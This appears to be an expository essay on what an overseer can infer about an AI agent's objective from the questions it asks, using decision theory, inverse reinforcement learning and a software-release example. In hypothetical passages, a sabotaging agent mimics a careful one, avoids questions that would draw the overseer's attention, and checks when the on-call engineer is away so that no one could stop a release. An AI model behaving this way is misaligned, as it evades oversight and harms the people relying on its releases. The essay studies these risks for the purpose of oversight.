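# Observationally equivalent objectives and what an overseer can infer from an AI's information-seeking

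## The inference problem and the ideas it needs

Inferring an AI agent's objective from its information-seeking means working backwards from the questions it asked before acting to what its choices aim at. This is one of a family of inverse problems in which an observer tries to recover preferences from behaviour. Economists have worked on such problems since the 1930s and computer scientists since the late 1990s, and both found that quite different preferences can produce identical behaviour. This matters especially to anyone overseeing an AI agent, because one objective that fits the agent's behaviour may be harmless and another dangerous.

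### An agent with an update to release

Suppose an AI agent maintains a piece of software and must decide whether to release an update that may be flawed. Before deciding, it can ask questions. A question here is any act that yields information, such as running a test, searching the bug reports or writing to the engineer who made the change. Economists call this an experiment or an information structure. The overseer is whoever observes the agent and tries to infer its objective. The overseer has a record of the questions, the answers, the alternatives the agent had and what it finally did, but the record does not include the objective.

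For a single decision, an economist would write the objective as a utility function, which gives a number to every combination of an action and a state of the world. With two actions and two states, four numbers are enough. Compare three such functions:

| Objective | Release a sound update | Release a flawed update | Hold a sound update | Hold a flawed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
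| Bold | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0 | 0 | +1 | −4 |

Under the careful objective, the penalty for releasing a flawed update is four times the reward for releasing a sound one. Under the bold objective, the penalty and reward are equal. The reversed objective is the careful one with "release" and "hold" exchanged, so an agent pursuing it does best by releasing flawed updates and holding back sound ones. A saboteur might have this objective, but a careful agent would behave the same way if someone had swapped its release and hold buttons.

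Let x be the probability the agent assigns to the update being flawed. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Releasing has an expected utility of (1 − x) × 1 + x × (−4) = 1 − 5x under the careful objective, and 1 − 2x under the bold one. Holding has an expected utility of 0 under both. So a careful agent releases when x is below 0.2, and a bold agent releases when x is below 0.5.

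### What a question is worth

The agent's probability before an answer is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. Suppose 30 in 100 updates of this kind have turned out flawed, so that the prior is x = 0.3, and suppose the agent can run a test. Out of those 100 updates the test would flag 27 of the 30 flawed ones and also, wrongly, 14 of the 70 sound ones. That makes 41 flagged updates, of which 27 are flawed, and a posterior of 27/41, or about 0.66. Of the 59 updates that pass, 3 are flawed, and the posterior is about 0.05. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in general form:

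posterior = P(answer | flawed) × x / [P(answer | flawed) × x + P(answer | sound) × (1 − x)]

Here P(answer | flawed) is the chance of getting that answer if the update is flawed. The two posteriors, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the prior of 0.3, as they always do for an agent that follows Bayes' rule.

Economists use the value function to work out how much a test is worth to an agent. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, defines it as the expected payoff of the best action at a given belief. For the careful objective it is V(x) = max(0, 1 − 5x), and for the bold one V(x) = max(0, 1 − 2x). As x goes from 0 to 1, both functions start at 1 and fall in a straight line to zero, the careful one at x = 0.2 and the bold one at x = 0.5, then stay flat. Each has one kink, at the belief where the agent switches from releasing to holding. The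 reversed objective makes holding worth 1 − 5x and releasing worth 0, so it has the same value function as the careful objective, which is why careful and reversed agents ask the same questions.

The value of information is the expected rise in the value function V from getting an answer before acting, which is the average of V over the possible posteriors minus V at the prior. Without the test, a careful agent at x = 0.3 holds the update and gets 0. With it, the agent releases whatever passes. Out of 100 updates, that means 56 sound releases and 3 flawed ones, for an average of (56 − 12)/100 = 0.44, which is also the value of the test. A bold agent at the same prior would release without the test and expect 0.40. The test raises that to (56 − 3)/100 = 0.53, a gain of only 0.13. If running the test reduced the expected value by 0.2, a careful agent would still run it and a bold one would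 release without testing, which is the sort of difference an overseer hopes to find in a record.

Some questions are worth nothing to either agent. If a test could only shift x from 0.3 to 0.25 or 0.35, the careful agent would hold and the bold agent would release whatever the answer. Both posteriors lie on the same straight stretch of the value function, so the expected value after the test equals the value at 0.3. A question has value only when its possible answers would put x on different sides of a kink. Since the value function is convex (it bends upwards, never downwards), no question has negative value before subtracting its cost.

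### Objectives that no record separates

The overseer cannot tell the careful agent from the bold one if every update on record looked bad from the start, with x at 0.5 or more, and the only test available was perfect. Without the test, both agents would hold the update and get 0. With it, both release the update if it proves sound and hold it if it proves flawed, which is worth 1 − x under either objective. They therefore value the test equally and act the same way after it, so seeing more cases of this kind would not help the overseer.

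Econometricians call two such explanations observationally equivalent. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, formally define two structures as observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the observable data. They give the example of a quantity whose average is the difference of two unknown numbers. With enough measurements you will know the difference, but infinitely many pairs of numbers have that difference, and more measurements can't determine which pair is right. An assumption from outside the data can, for instance that the second number is three times the first.

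The phrase is always relative to a kind of data. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks what a researcher could learn from an unlimited amount of the type of data they have, and treats this question as prior to estimation. He recounts a textbook case from 1915, when the economist Philip Wright pointed out that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out as demand shifted. People looking only at prices and quantities had mistaken one mechanism for the other, and more of the same data would not have helped.

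In the software example, a different kind of case does help. Suppose an update with x = 0.3 arrives on a day when the test is down. The careful agent holds it because releasing it has an expected utility of −0.5, while the bold agent releases it for an expected 0.4. One such day lets the overseer tell apart two objectives that fit the whole earlier record equally well. The overseer should care about this difference even before it shows up in behaviour, because on such a day the bold agent would release an update with a 30 per cent chance of being flawed.

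Often the data narrow the objective down, but not to a single function. The objective is then identified up to some class of changes, meaning that the data determine it except for changes in that class, which leave the record as it was. Suppose the careful objective gave an extra 10 whenever the update was sound, whether or not the agent released it. The agent cannot affect whether the update is sound, so the bonus cannot alter any decision. It cannot alter the value of a question either, because the posteriors average out to the prior, so the expected bonus is the same whether or not the agent asks. By Whitmeyer's main theorem, enough data on how an agent values information, including some measured differences in utility, identify the utility function up to a payoff that does not depend on the action, and up to the names of the actions.

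Some differences between the objectives in that class matter to an overseer, and others don't. The bonus for sound updates has no effect on the AI's choices, so an overseer loses nothing by not knowing about it. The difference between the careful objective and the reversed one does matter, and only the names of the actions distinguish them.

### From one decision to many

An agent that can test several times before releasing faces a chain of decisions. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out in the form that economists and computer scientists now share. At each step the agent is in a state, which for the release agent includes its current x. It picks an action, and chance determines the next state. The objective is now a reward function, r(s, a), which gives the payoff from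 taking action a in state s. For the release agent, this is a small negative number for running a test and the payoffs in the table for releasing or holding. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, such as "test while x is between 0.1 and 0.6, release below that, hold above it".

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts β^t times its face value. The agent's aim is the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and the value function becomes the highest such sum that the agent can expect from its current state. It satisfies Bellman's equation, which ties each state to the ones that may follow:

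V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + β × the expected V of the next state ]

Patience also affects whether an agent tests. Suppose the earlier test is free but takes a day. With β = 0.9, a bold agent at x = 0.3 expects 0.9 × 0.53, or about 0.48, from waiting for the result and 0.40 from releasing at once, so it tests. With β = 0.7, waiting is worth only 0.37, so it releases without testing. A careful agent tests in both cases because otherwise it would hold and get nothing. An overseer who sees an agent skip a test may therefore be seeing impatience as much as a taste for risk.

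### Two lines of research

*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces the economic research on inferring preferences from choices, which began with Paul Samuelson in 1938. Samuelson proposed that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. His weak axiom forbids the consumer from revealing the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban to longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Both men assumed that an observer could see what a consumer would buy at every price. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and asked what a finite list of purchases can establish, which is much closer to an overseer's position.

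Suppose a shopper buys two loaves on a day when a loaf costs 2 and an apple costs 1. The next day the prices have swapped, and the shopper buys two apples. Each time, the other purchase would have cost half as much. No utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can account for this. Afriat proved that an increasing and continuous utility function explains a list of purchases if and only if the list contains no cycle like this one, meaning a cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict (as stated in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

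Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some restriction like "increasing", the theory has no testable content, because a constant utility function fits every dataset. A shopper who is indifferent between all bundles may buy anything, including the loaves and then the apples. Even with the restriction, a list that passes the test does not single out one utility function. If the purchases fit any utility function under which the shopper always prefers a little more of something, they also fit one that is continuous and concave (each extra unit adds no more than the last). The purchases therefore cannot show whether the shopper's real preferences have those properties.

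Computer scientists met the same problem in work on robots and learning programs. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the task of recovering the reward function that an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. This is now called inverse reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning, in which a program is given a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell observed that the reward function is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour.

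Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as the key issue. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which corresponds to the shopper's constant utility. To choose among the rewards that fit, they used a rule of thumb that favours one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. A computer can find such a reward efficiently, but the choice comes from the rule, not the behaviour.

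Rawat and Rust give another trivial reward, for agents whose choices are partly random. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. In the standard model of such agents, this reward fits any behaviour perfectly, but it is like explaining a person's habits by saying that the person likes those habits. Less trivial rewards also fit, because potential shaping (adding the discounted change in some score of the situation) leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

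Rawat and Rust argue that recovering rewards, rather than just summarising behaviour, helps predict what people will do in circumstances that have not yet occurred. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would respond. But two rewards that are observationally equivalent in one environment can lead to different behaviour once the environment changes, so a reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly may still give wrong predictions.

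Russell's original paper also asked whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later work assumed an expert who has finished learning and acts well, but Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) took up Russell's question a quarter of a century later in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. They argue that a learner's improvement reveals information about the reward, since when a learner abandons an inferior option is a clue to how inferior it is. The release agent is a learner in this sense while it is still testing its update. Suppose it has worked x down to 0.1 and can buy a perfect test for 0.2. Under the careful objective the test is worth 0.4, so the agent buys it. Under the bold objective the test is worth 0.1, so the agent stops testing.

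## Recording an AI's questions and setting aside those that fit any objective

When an agent stops testing at x = 0.1, an overseer can take that as a sign of the bold objective only if the overseer knows that a perfect test was still available at a cost of 0.2. A list of the tests the agent ran would include neither the test nor its cost. The overseer's inferences depend on what the log contains, so the overseer has to decide on its contents before the agent starts work.

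### What to log

The simplest record is a list of questions. Suppose its only entry is that the agent, at x = 0.3, ran the imperfect test from the earlier example at no cost. Careful, bold and reversed agents would all have done this. Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018), in *Private Sequential Learning*, showed that someone who sees all of a learner's questions but none of the answers may be unable to tell what the learner found, so the overseer must log the answers too.

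The overseer can use the answers to track the agent's beliefs. If the agent started at x = 0.3 and uses Bayes' rule, a pass lowered x to about 0.05 and a flag raised it to about 0.66. Whether the agent actually holds those beliefs is a separate question, but the overseer could not estimate them without the answers.

The overseer can detect the reversed objective by also looking at the agent's later actions. A careful agent releases updates that pass the test and holds those that the test flags, while a reversed agent does the opposite. Their questions alone could not have revealed this difference, because they are identical. The careful and bold agents still look alike, since both release at 0.05 and hold at 0.66.

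To tell a careful agent from a bold one, the overseer needs to know what else the agent could have done and what it would give up by asking, including time, computing power and part of any query limit. When running the test means giving up 0.2 in payoff, only the careful agent runs it. But if the log omits the alternatives, a bold agent that skipped the test looks the same as any agent that released when the test was unavailable. It is best to log all this as the agent works, because an available tool that goes unused leaves no record.

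### What the agent is trying to find out

An overseer has to know what information an agent wanted before asking why it wanted it. People can often tell this about each other. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed 16 volunteers who shook an opaque box to work out what was inside. In one round they had to say whether the box held 5 or 15 coins, and in the other whether the one solid object inside was a sphere or a cube. All 16 got both right. Then 100 other people watched pairs of videos, one from each round, with no sound and no visible faces, and judged which video came from which round. They were right 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

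The observers might have been recognising only successful shaking, rather than what the players wanted to know, so the researchers made the game harder. Only 4 of 18 new players answered correctly in both rounds, but 100 new observers still got 65.9 per cent right, and they did well even with players who had failed both rounds. People might also shake a box of coins differently from a box holding a single solid, whatever they want to learn. In a third experiment the box therefore always held the same 20 small cubes, although the 18 players didn't know this, and observers scored 63.7 per cent. Observers did equally well in a fourth experiment, with only two sentences of explanation. In the fifth, the researchers showed people the videos and asked why the players were shaking the boxes, and 75 per cent answered in terms of seeking information. Observers seem to have relied on the players' movements,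 since players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

Observers can also tell an attempt to learn something from an attempt to do something. For *Learning or doing?*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024) made 216 videos of people handling a box. Some people were trying to work out the number, shape or size of the objects inside, while others were trying to shuffle the objects, make them collide or make them jump into the air. The 100 observers distinguished the learners from the doers, even when they did not know which tasks they would see. The fuller 2025 account, *Learning looks different from doing*, adds that when observers named the wrong task, it tended to be of the same type (learning or doing) as the right one.

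In all these experiments, the observers worked out what information a player wanted. A player who shakes a box to count the coins may want to win, to please the experimenter or to get home early, and nobody asked the observers which. An overseer reading an AI's log may find it even easier to tell what information the AI wanted, because a search query usually names its subject, but must still work out why the AI wanted it. Suppose the release agent looks up when the on-call engineer will be away. The overseer can be fairly sure that the agent wants to know this, but can't tell from the query whether it wants to avoid a release that nobody could repair or to make one that nobody could stop.

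### Free answers are worth having under any objective

Some questions don't help tell such purposes apart, because the agent would have asked them whatever its objective. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a similar proof in a note he never published, and the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

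The proof is short. For any fixed action, expected utility is a straight line in x. The value function V(x) is the height of whichever line is highest at x, and the highest of several straight lines is always a convex function. Now suppose a free question has possible answers numbered k = 1, 2 and so on, where answer k has probability p_k and would move the agent to the posterior x_k. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

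Σ p_k V(x_k) ≥ V(Σ p_k x_k) = V(x)

The left side is the agent's expected payoff if it asks first. The right side is its expected payoff if it acts immediately, because the posteriors average to the prior. The payoffs can take any values.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives this version along with Good's own, which needs no convexity. Good's comes down to the order in which the agent does two things, choosing and adding up. These are the total payoffs over 100 updates under the careful objective, at a prior of 0.3:

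| Action | Updates that pass | Updates the test flags | All updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 56 − 12 = 44 | 14 − 108 = −94 | −50 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the agent must pick one row for all the updates, and the best it can do is 0. With the test, it can pick the better entry in each column, for a total of 44. Picking column by column can never do worse than picking a row, because the agent can pick the same row in every column. The gain is zero only when one action is at least as good as the others after every answer.

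So if the release agent runs a free test, the overseer learns nothing about its objective. Good replied to Ayer that consulting evidence one already has is also an observation, so an agent also has reason to reread its own notes under any objective, provided that rereading is free.

A "free" question must cost no money and must also leave the situation as it was. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up before it is needed. The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusion from the answer and act on it, because someone who expects to misread an answer has a good reason not to ask.

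Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases where knowing the answer to a question, or merely looking for it, leaves someone worse off. A reader who enjoys a crime novel for the suspense should refuse a free plot summary. In another case, a reliable predictor has filled a black box and a white box according to whether she expected you to look out of the window to see if it is raining. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white box. If she didn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black box. You think both equally likely. Without looking, you would take the white box and expect $1. If you looked, you would conclude that she had foreseen it and take the black box, which by your present probabilities is worth 50 cents, so you would rather not find out whether it is raining.

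That case assumes an agent that judges acts by what they cause. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem also fails for agents that follow evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that the act was done. Such an agent may turn down free information because looking at it would itself be a bad sign.

An AI agent that knows someone reads its questions may have a reason not to ask some of them. If asking how the release controls work would lead the overseer to restrict its access, the agent loses something by asking, even though the search itself uses no resources. An agent with a harmful objective could then have more reason than others to avoid such questions, so the overseer can't treat their absence as reassuring.

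### Sharper questions and noisier copies

Good's theorem compares asking with not asking. David Blackwell's theorem, from 1951, compares one question with another. Suppose the agent can read the test's result either in a full report or on a faulty dashboard, which shows half of the flags, at random, as passes. Economists call the dashboard a garbling of the report, meaning a copy with noise added. At a prior of 0.3 the two compare as follows:

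| Source | x after a flag | x after a pass | Worth to a careful agent | Worth to a bold agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Dashboard | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.065 |

A pass on the dashboard is weaker evidence because some flawed updates also pass. It leaves x just above 0.2, where a careful agent still holds, so the dashboard is useless to that agent. To a bold agent, the dashboard is worth half as much as the report.

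The report does better than the dashboard for both objectives, and it would do at least as well for any other. An agent with the report can toss a coin whenever it sees a flag and treat heads as a pass. This gives the same mix of answers as the dashboard, so any plan for using the dashboard works equally well with the report. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* makes this argument and adds that noise can only pull posteriors towards the prior, as it does here when 0.05 becomes 0.21. Every expected-utility maximiser therefore likes the sharper question at least as much as the noisier copy.

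Blackwell also proved the converse, that if everyone weakly prefers one question to another, whatever decision they face, then the second is a noisier copy of the first. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) strengthens this result by fixing the prior and the available actions and letting only the utility function vary. An overseer is in a similar position when they know what the agent can do and roughly what it believes, but not its objective.

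The word "weakly" matters in practice because extra information can be worth nothing to an agent. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, has an exercise about a test that is right three times out of four. The agent has to guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, and gets 1 if it is right. Two independent runs are more informative than one, since anyone who has seen both can ignore the second. But a second result that agrees with the first leaves the guess unchanged, and one that disagrees makes the two states equally likely again, so the first guess is still as good as the other. The second run therefore doesn't raise the agent's expected payoff, and the agent might skip it even if it were free.

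When two questions are equally easy to ask and one gives a noisier version of the other's answer, an overseer should infer nothing about an agent's objective from its choice of the less noisy one. Choosing the noisier one is more informative, because it means either that the difference doesn't affect the agent's decision or that the less noisy question is harder to ask in some way the overseer has missed.

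### Learning as a means to almost any end

Both theorems concern a decision that the agent already faces. An agent with a long-range objective will also face decisions that nobody has listed yet, and a looser argument from AI safety applies to these. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some means are useful for so many ends that capable agents will tend to pursue them whatever they ultimately want. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists information among the means that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed, along with staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping options open.

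Tarsney makes the idea precise by imagining an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules none out. A means is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. He describes each option by the lotteries it leaves open, meaning the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could still bring about by some strategy. An answer the agent gets without giving anything up never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore the answer, and it often adds some, because the agent can make its action depend on the answer.

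Agents with very different long-term objectives would read all the documentation they can find and work out who approves releases. An overseer who sees an agent do this shouldn't take it as evidence of a plot, but shouldn't assume it is harmless either, since a saboteur would want the same information.

The argument covers most long-range objectives but leaves out some objectives that matter. An agent whose objective is limited to the current update gains nothing from information that will be useful next month. If an agent assigned that update spends resources to get such information, the overseer has some evidence that its objective extends beyond the task, or that it seeks information for its own sake.

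The argument also doesn't establish how much an agent would give up to learn. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the corresponding point about power. Most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. Likewise, an agent can want some information and still stop searching as soon as the search requires a lot of resources or would harm someone.

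The argument also cannot always predict which of two things an agent will choose to learn. Tarsney proves that no convergent means can rank all of an agent's options. In many situations, one cannot rank the options without knowing something about the agent's objective. He expects the argument to be more predictive, however, for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Choices that depend on the objective

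An agent's choices are evidence about its objective when rival objectives recommend different choices, and the simplest way to make them differ is to charge for the test. The payoff for releasing a sound update stays at 1, and c is the penalty for releasing a flawed one, which is 4 for the careful objective and 1 for the bold one. At x = 0.3, an agent that runs the imperfect test and releases whatever passes expects (56 − 3c)/100. Without the test, it expects (70 − 30c)/100 from releasing and 0 from holding. The test is worth the first figure minus the larger of the other two. This difference is at least 0.2 when c is between about 1.3 and 12, so the overseer can infer that an agent that pays 0.2 for the test has a penalty in that range, whereas taking a free test would not rule out any penalty.

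Declining a test is also evidence about an agent's objective, but it is harder to interpret. An agent that declines the test at 0.2 has a penalty below about 1.3 or above about 12. It may be reckless, or so timid that it expects to hold nearly every update anyway. Its next action shows which, because the reckless agent releases the update and the timid one holds it. If an agent declines a free answer, the overseer should check whether the answer could have changed its decision, and whether asking was really free, before drawing any conclusion about the objective.

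The overseer can also learn from a choice between two questions when neither is a noisier copy of the other, which is common. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) calls Blackwell's order "severely partial" because it ranks one question above another only if the first is better under every utility function. An overseer who can rule out some objectives in advance can rank more pairs. Suppose the agent decides how many users should get an update, and the overseer is sure that if a wider release beats a narrower one at some level of quality, it also does at every higher level. Economists call this the single-crossing property. Under it, an order that Erich Lehmann introduced in 1988 ranks some pairs that Blackwell's does not. Choosing the better question in such a pair fits every objective with the property, so choosing the worse one when both take the same resources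 suggests that the overseer's assumption was wrong.

Suppose the release agent can run only one of two free scans. Out of 100 updates, a strict scan flags all 30 flawed ones but also 35 of the 70 sound ones. A lenient scan flags only 15 of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. An update that passes the strict scan is therefore certain to be sound, and one that the lenient scan flags is certain to be flawed. Adding noise to either scan's results could not reproduce the other's, because noise cannot create the certainty that the other scan provides.

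A careful agent gains 0.35 from the strict scan by releasing the 35 sound updates that pass. It gains 0.10 from the lenient scan, because 15 flawed updates pass along with the 70 sound ones. A bold agent gains 0.15 from the lenient scan but nothing from the strict one, because x is only 0.46 even after a flag and it would release the update anyway. The overseer can therefore tell a careful agent from a bold one by which scan it chooses, even when both scans are free. A reversed agent would choose the strict scan, as the careful one does, but then hold every update that passed.

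## Working out which objectives lead to the same choice of question

An agent's objective affects which questions it asks only through its value function, so objectives as different as the careful and reversed ones can lead to the same questions. Economists have worked out exactly when this happens for a single decision.

### From an objective to the value of a question

Suppose the agent has an update with x = 0.4 and can run a test that will move x to 0.1 or 0.7, with equal chances. (Out of 100 such updates, 40 are flawed. The test flags 35 of these and also 15 of the 60 sound ones.) The test is worth the average of V at the two posteriors minus V at the prior:

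½V(0.1) + ½V(0.7) − V(0.4)

| Objective | V(0.1) | V(0.7) | V(0.4) | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bold | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Reversed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Careful, plus 10 if the update is sound | 9.5 | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |

At a price of 0.22, the careful and reversed agents would buy the test and the bold agent would not.

The last row includes the earlier bonus for sound updates, which adds 10 × (1 − x) to the value function. That is 9 after a pass, 3 after a flag and 6 before the test, and since 6 is the average of 9 and 3, the bonus cancels out. So does any function that is linear in beliefs, which with two states means any function of the form α + βx. If answer k has probability p_k and leads to the posterior x_k, adding such a function to V changes the value of the question to

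Σ p_k [V(x_k) + α + βx_k] − [V(x) + α + βx] = [Σ p_k V(x_k) − V(x)] + β[Σ p_k x_k − x]

The first bracket on the right is the original value. The second is zero, because the posteriors average to the prior.

Only linear functions cancel for every question. In *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, Azrieli and Lehrer (2004) consider an outside observer who knows how much utility an agent gets from each question but never sees its actions. They prove that two value functions that fit all such data can differ only by a linear function, even if the agent always starts from the same prior. The proof uses a question with three answers. Two of them lead to any two beliefs the observer chooses, and the third brings the average back to the prior. The observer compares this question with a version that reports the first two answers as one. The third answer contributes the same amount to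 both versions, so it cancels in the comparison. If the two value functions assign the same value to each version, the difference between the functions at the merged belief must be the weighted average of their differences at the two separate beliefs. A difference with that property for every pair of beliefs is linear.

When the gap is not linear, one agent may still value every question at least as highly as another does. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) shows that this happens exactly when the first agent in effect faces the second agent's decision plus a separate one about the same unknown state, and adds up the two payoffs. Equivalently, the first agent's value function minus the second's must be convex. The careful agent's value function minus the bold agent's falls until x = 0.2, rises until 0.5 and then stays flat. It bends upwards at 0.2 and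 downwards at 0.5, so neither agent values every question at least as highly as the other does. The careful agent values the test in the table more, but the bold agent gained more from the lenient scan.

### What a list of preferred questions establishes

Whitmeyer studies the reverse problem, in which an observer has a finite list of an agent's preferences between questions and wants to recover the decision behind them. Each entry is either a strict preference for one question over another or an indifference between the two. The observer knows the possible states and the agent's prior, and knows that the agent follows Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Whitmeyer also covers the case where the prior is unknown.

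His first result is that a suitable finite list identifies the agent's undominated actions, apart from their names, and the beliefs at which each is best. An action is undominated if there is some belief at which it is strictly better than every other. For the careful agent at a prior of 0.4, three comparisons are enough:

| Finer question: posteriors and their chances | Coarser question | Careful agent's expected payoff | What the observer learns |
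|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (¼), 0.2 (¼) or 0.7 (½) | 0.1 (½) or 0.7 (½) | 0.25 from either | V is straight from 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.2 (¾) or 1 (¼) | No question | 0 from either | V is straight from 0.2 to 1 |
| 0.1 (¼), 0.3 (¼) or 0.6 (½) | 0.2 (½) or 0.6 (½) | 0.125 from the finer, 0 from the coarser | V bends between 0.1 and 0.3 |

In each row, the coarser question merges two of the finer question's answers into one. Because V is convex, the agent loses value from the merger if V bends between the beliefs those two answers produce, and loses nothing if V is straight there. If the agent is indifferent in the first two rows and strictly prefers the finer question in the third, an observer can conclude that V has a single bend, at exactly 0.2. The agent must therefore have two undominated actions, one best below 0.2 and the other best above it.

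The general proof works the same way. Each undominated action is best in one region of beliefs, and V is linear within that region. Linearity in each region follows from one indifference between a question that leads to the region's corners and a coarser question that merges them. For each pair of neighbouring regions, one strict preference establishes that V bends at their shared boundary. The number of actions is finite, so the number of comparisons is too.

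The theorem concerns what some list of comparisons could establish, but an overseer's record may not contain that list. Whoever chose the three comparisons above already knew to look at 0.2. Without that knowledge, an overseer would have to search for the threshold by trial and error. Indifference is also hard to observe, because an indifferent agent still has to pick one of the questions.

Whitmeyer's second result is that rankings of questions never determine the scale of the utility function. Multiplying every payoff in the careful objective by 10 makes every question worth ten times as much, so their order stays the same. Any list of rankings that fits the careful objective therefore also fits the multiplied one.

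A few measurements can fix the scale. For his third result, Whitmeyer supplements the rankings with some measurements of how much more utility the agent expects from one question than from another. Suppose the observer has already found the careful agent's threshold at 0.2. Adding a linear function to V doesn't affect the comparisons, so the observer can set V to zero above the threshold. Below it, V is then a straight line that reaches zero at 0.2, so it equals ψ(1 − 5x) for some positive number ψ. The original test leads to 0.1 with a chance of 0.5. Another test leads to 0.1 with a chance of 0.6 and otherwise to 0.85. V is 0.5ψ at 0.1 and zero at each test's other outcome, so the second test is better by (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5ψ, or 0.05ψ. If the measured difference is 0.05, then ψ = 1. When there are more than two actions, one such measurement for each pair of neighbouring regions is enough.

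The last step is to get from the value function to the utility function. Like the bonus for sound updates, any payoff that does not depend on the action adds a linear function of beliefs to V and changes no question's value. If the extra payoff differs between two undominated actions, V rises by one linear function where the first action is best and by a different one where the second is best. This change is not linear, so the value of some question must change. Rankings and measured differences together therefore identify the utility function up to the names of the actions and a payoff that does not depend on the action.

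The result covers only undominated actions. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give an example with two states and four options. Option A pays 3 in state one and nothing in state two, B pays 2 in both, C pays nothing in state one and 2.5 in state two, and D pays nothing in either. As state two becomes more likely, the best option changes from A to B at a probability of 1/3 and from B to C at 4/5, but D is never the best. If D paid −1,000 instead of nothing, every question would be worth exactly as much as before. An overseer therefore cannot infer from an agent's questions how strongly it is averse to an action that it never has a reason to take.

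The available actions also shape the value function, so an agent's questions can change while its objective stays the same. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) describes a doctor who can either put a patient's injured hand in a cast or do nothing. If the doctor's belief makes the two equally good, any information helps the doctor choose. If an insurer then starts to cover stretching and exercises, this milder treatment may be best at that belief and all nearby ones, which makes a test that could shift the belief only slightly worthless. An overseer who sees an AI stop running such tests should therefore check whether it has gained an intermediate option before concluding that its objective has changed.

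### Careful and reversed agents agree at every price

Whitmeyer does not discuss AI systems or saboteurs, so applying his results to them goes beyond his papers. Write u_C for the careful utility function and u_R for the reversed one. The reversed objective exchanges the payoffs of the two actions:

u_R(release, state) = u_C(hold, state)

u_R(hold, state) = u_C(release, state)

At any belief x, both agents compare the same two expected utilities and take the larger. The utilities belong to opposite actions for the two agents, but the larger one is the same, so V_R(x) = V_C(x) for every x. Every question therefore has the same value to both agents at every prior. If asking a question lowers either agent's utility by c, each agent's net gain is the question's value minus c. So for any list of questions, each with its own c, the careful agent's best choice is also best for the reversed agent,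 even if that choice is to ask nothing.

The same holds if the agents can design their own questions and more precise answers carry a larger penalty, so long as the penalty is subtracted from the payoff and is the same for both agents. The penalties differ if a saboteur has more reason than a careful agent to avoid questions that attract attention.

The proof also works for more than two actions. Shuffling the payoffs among the actions never changes the value function. With four actions, there are 24 possible arrangements, including the original. Many of the resulting objectives would be absurd, but an overseer has a problem if even one is both plausible and dangerous.

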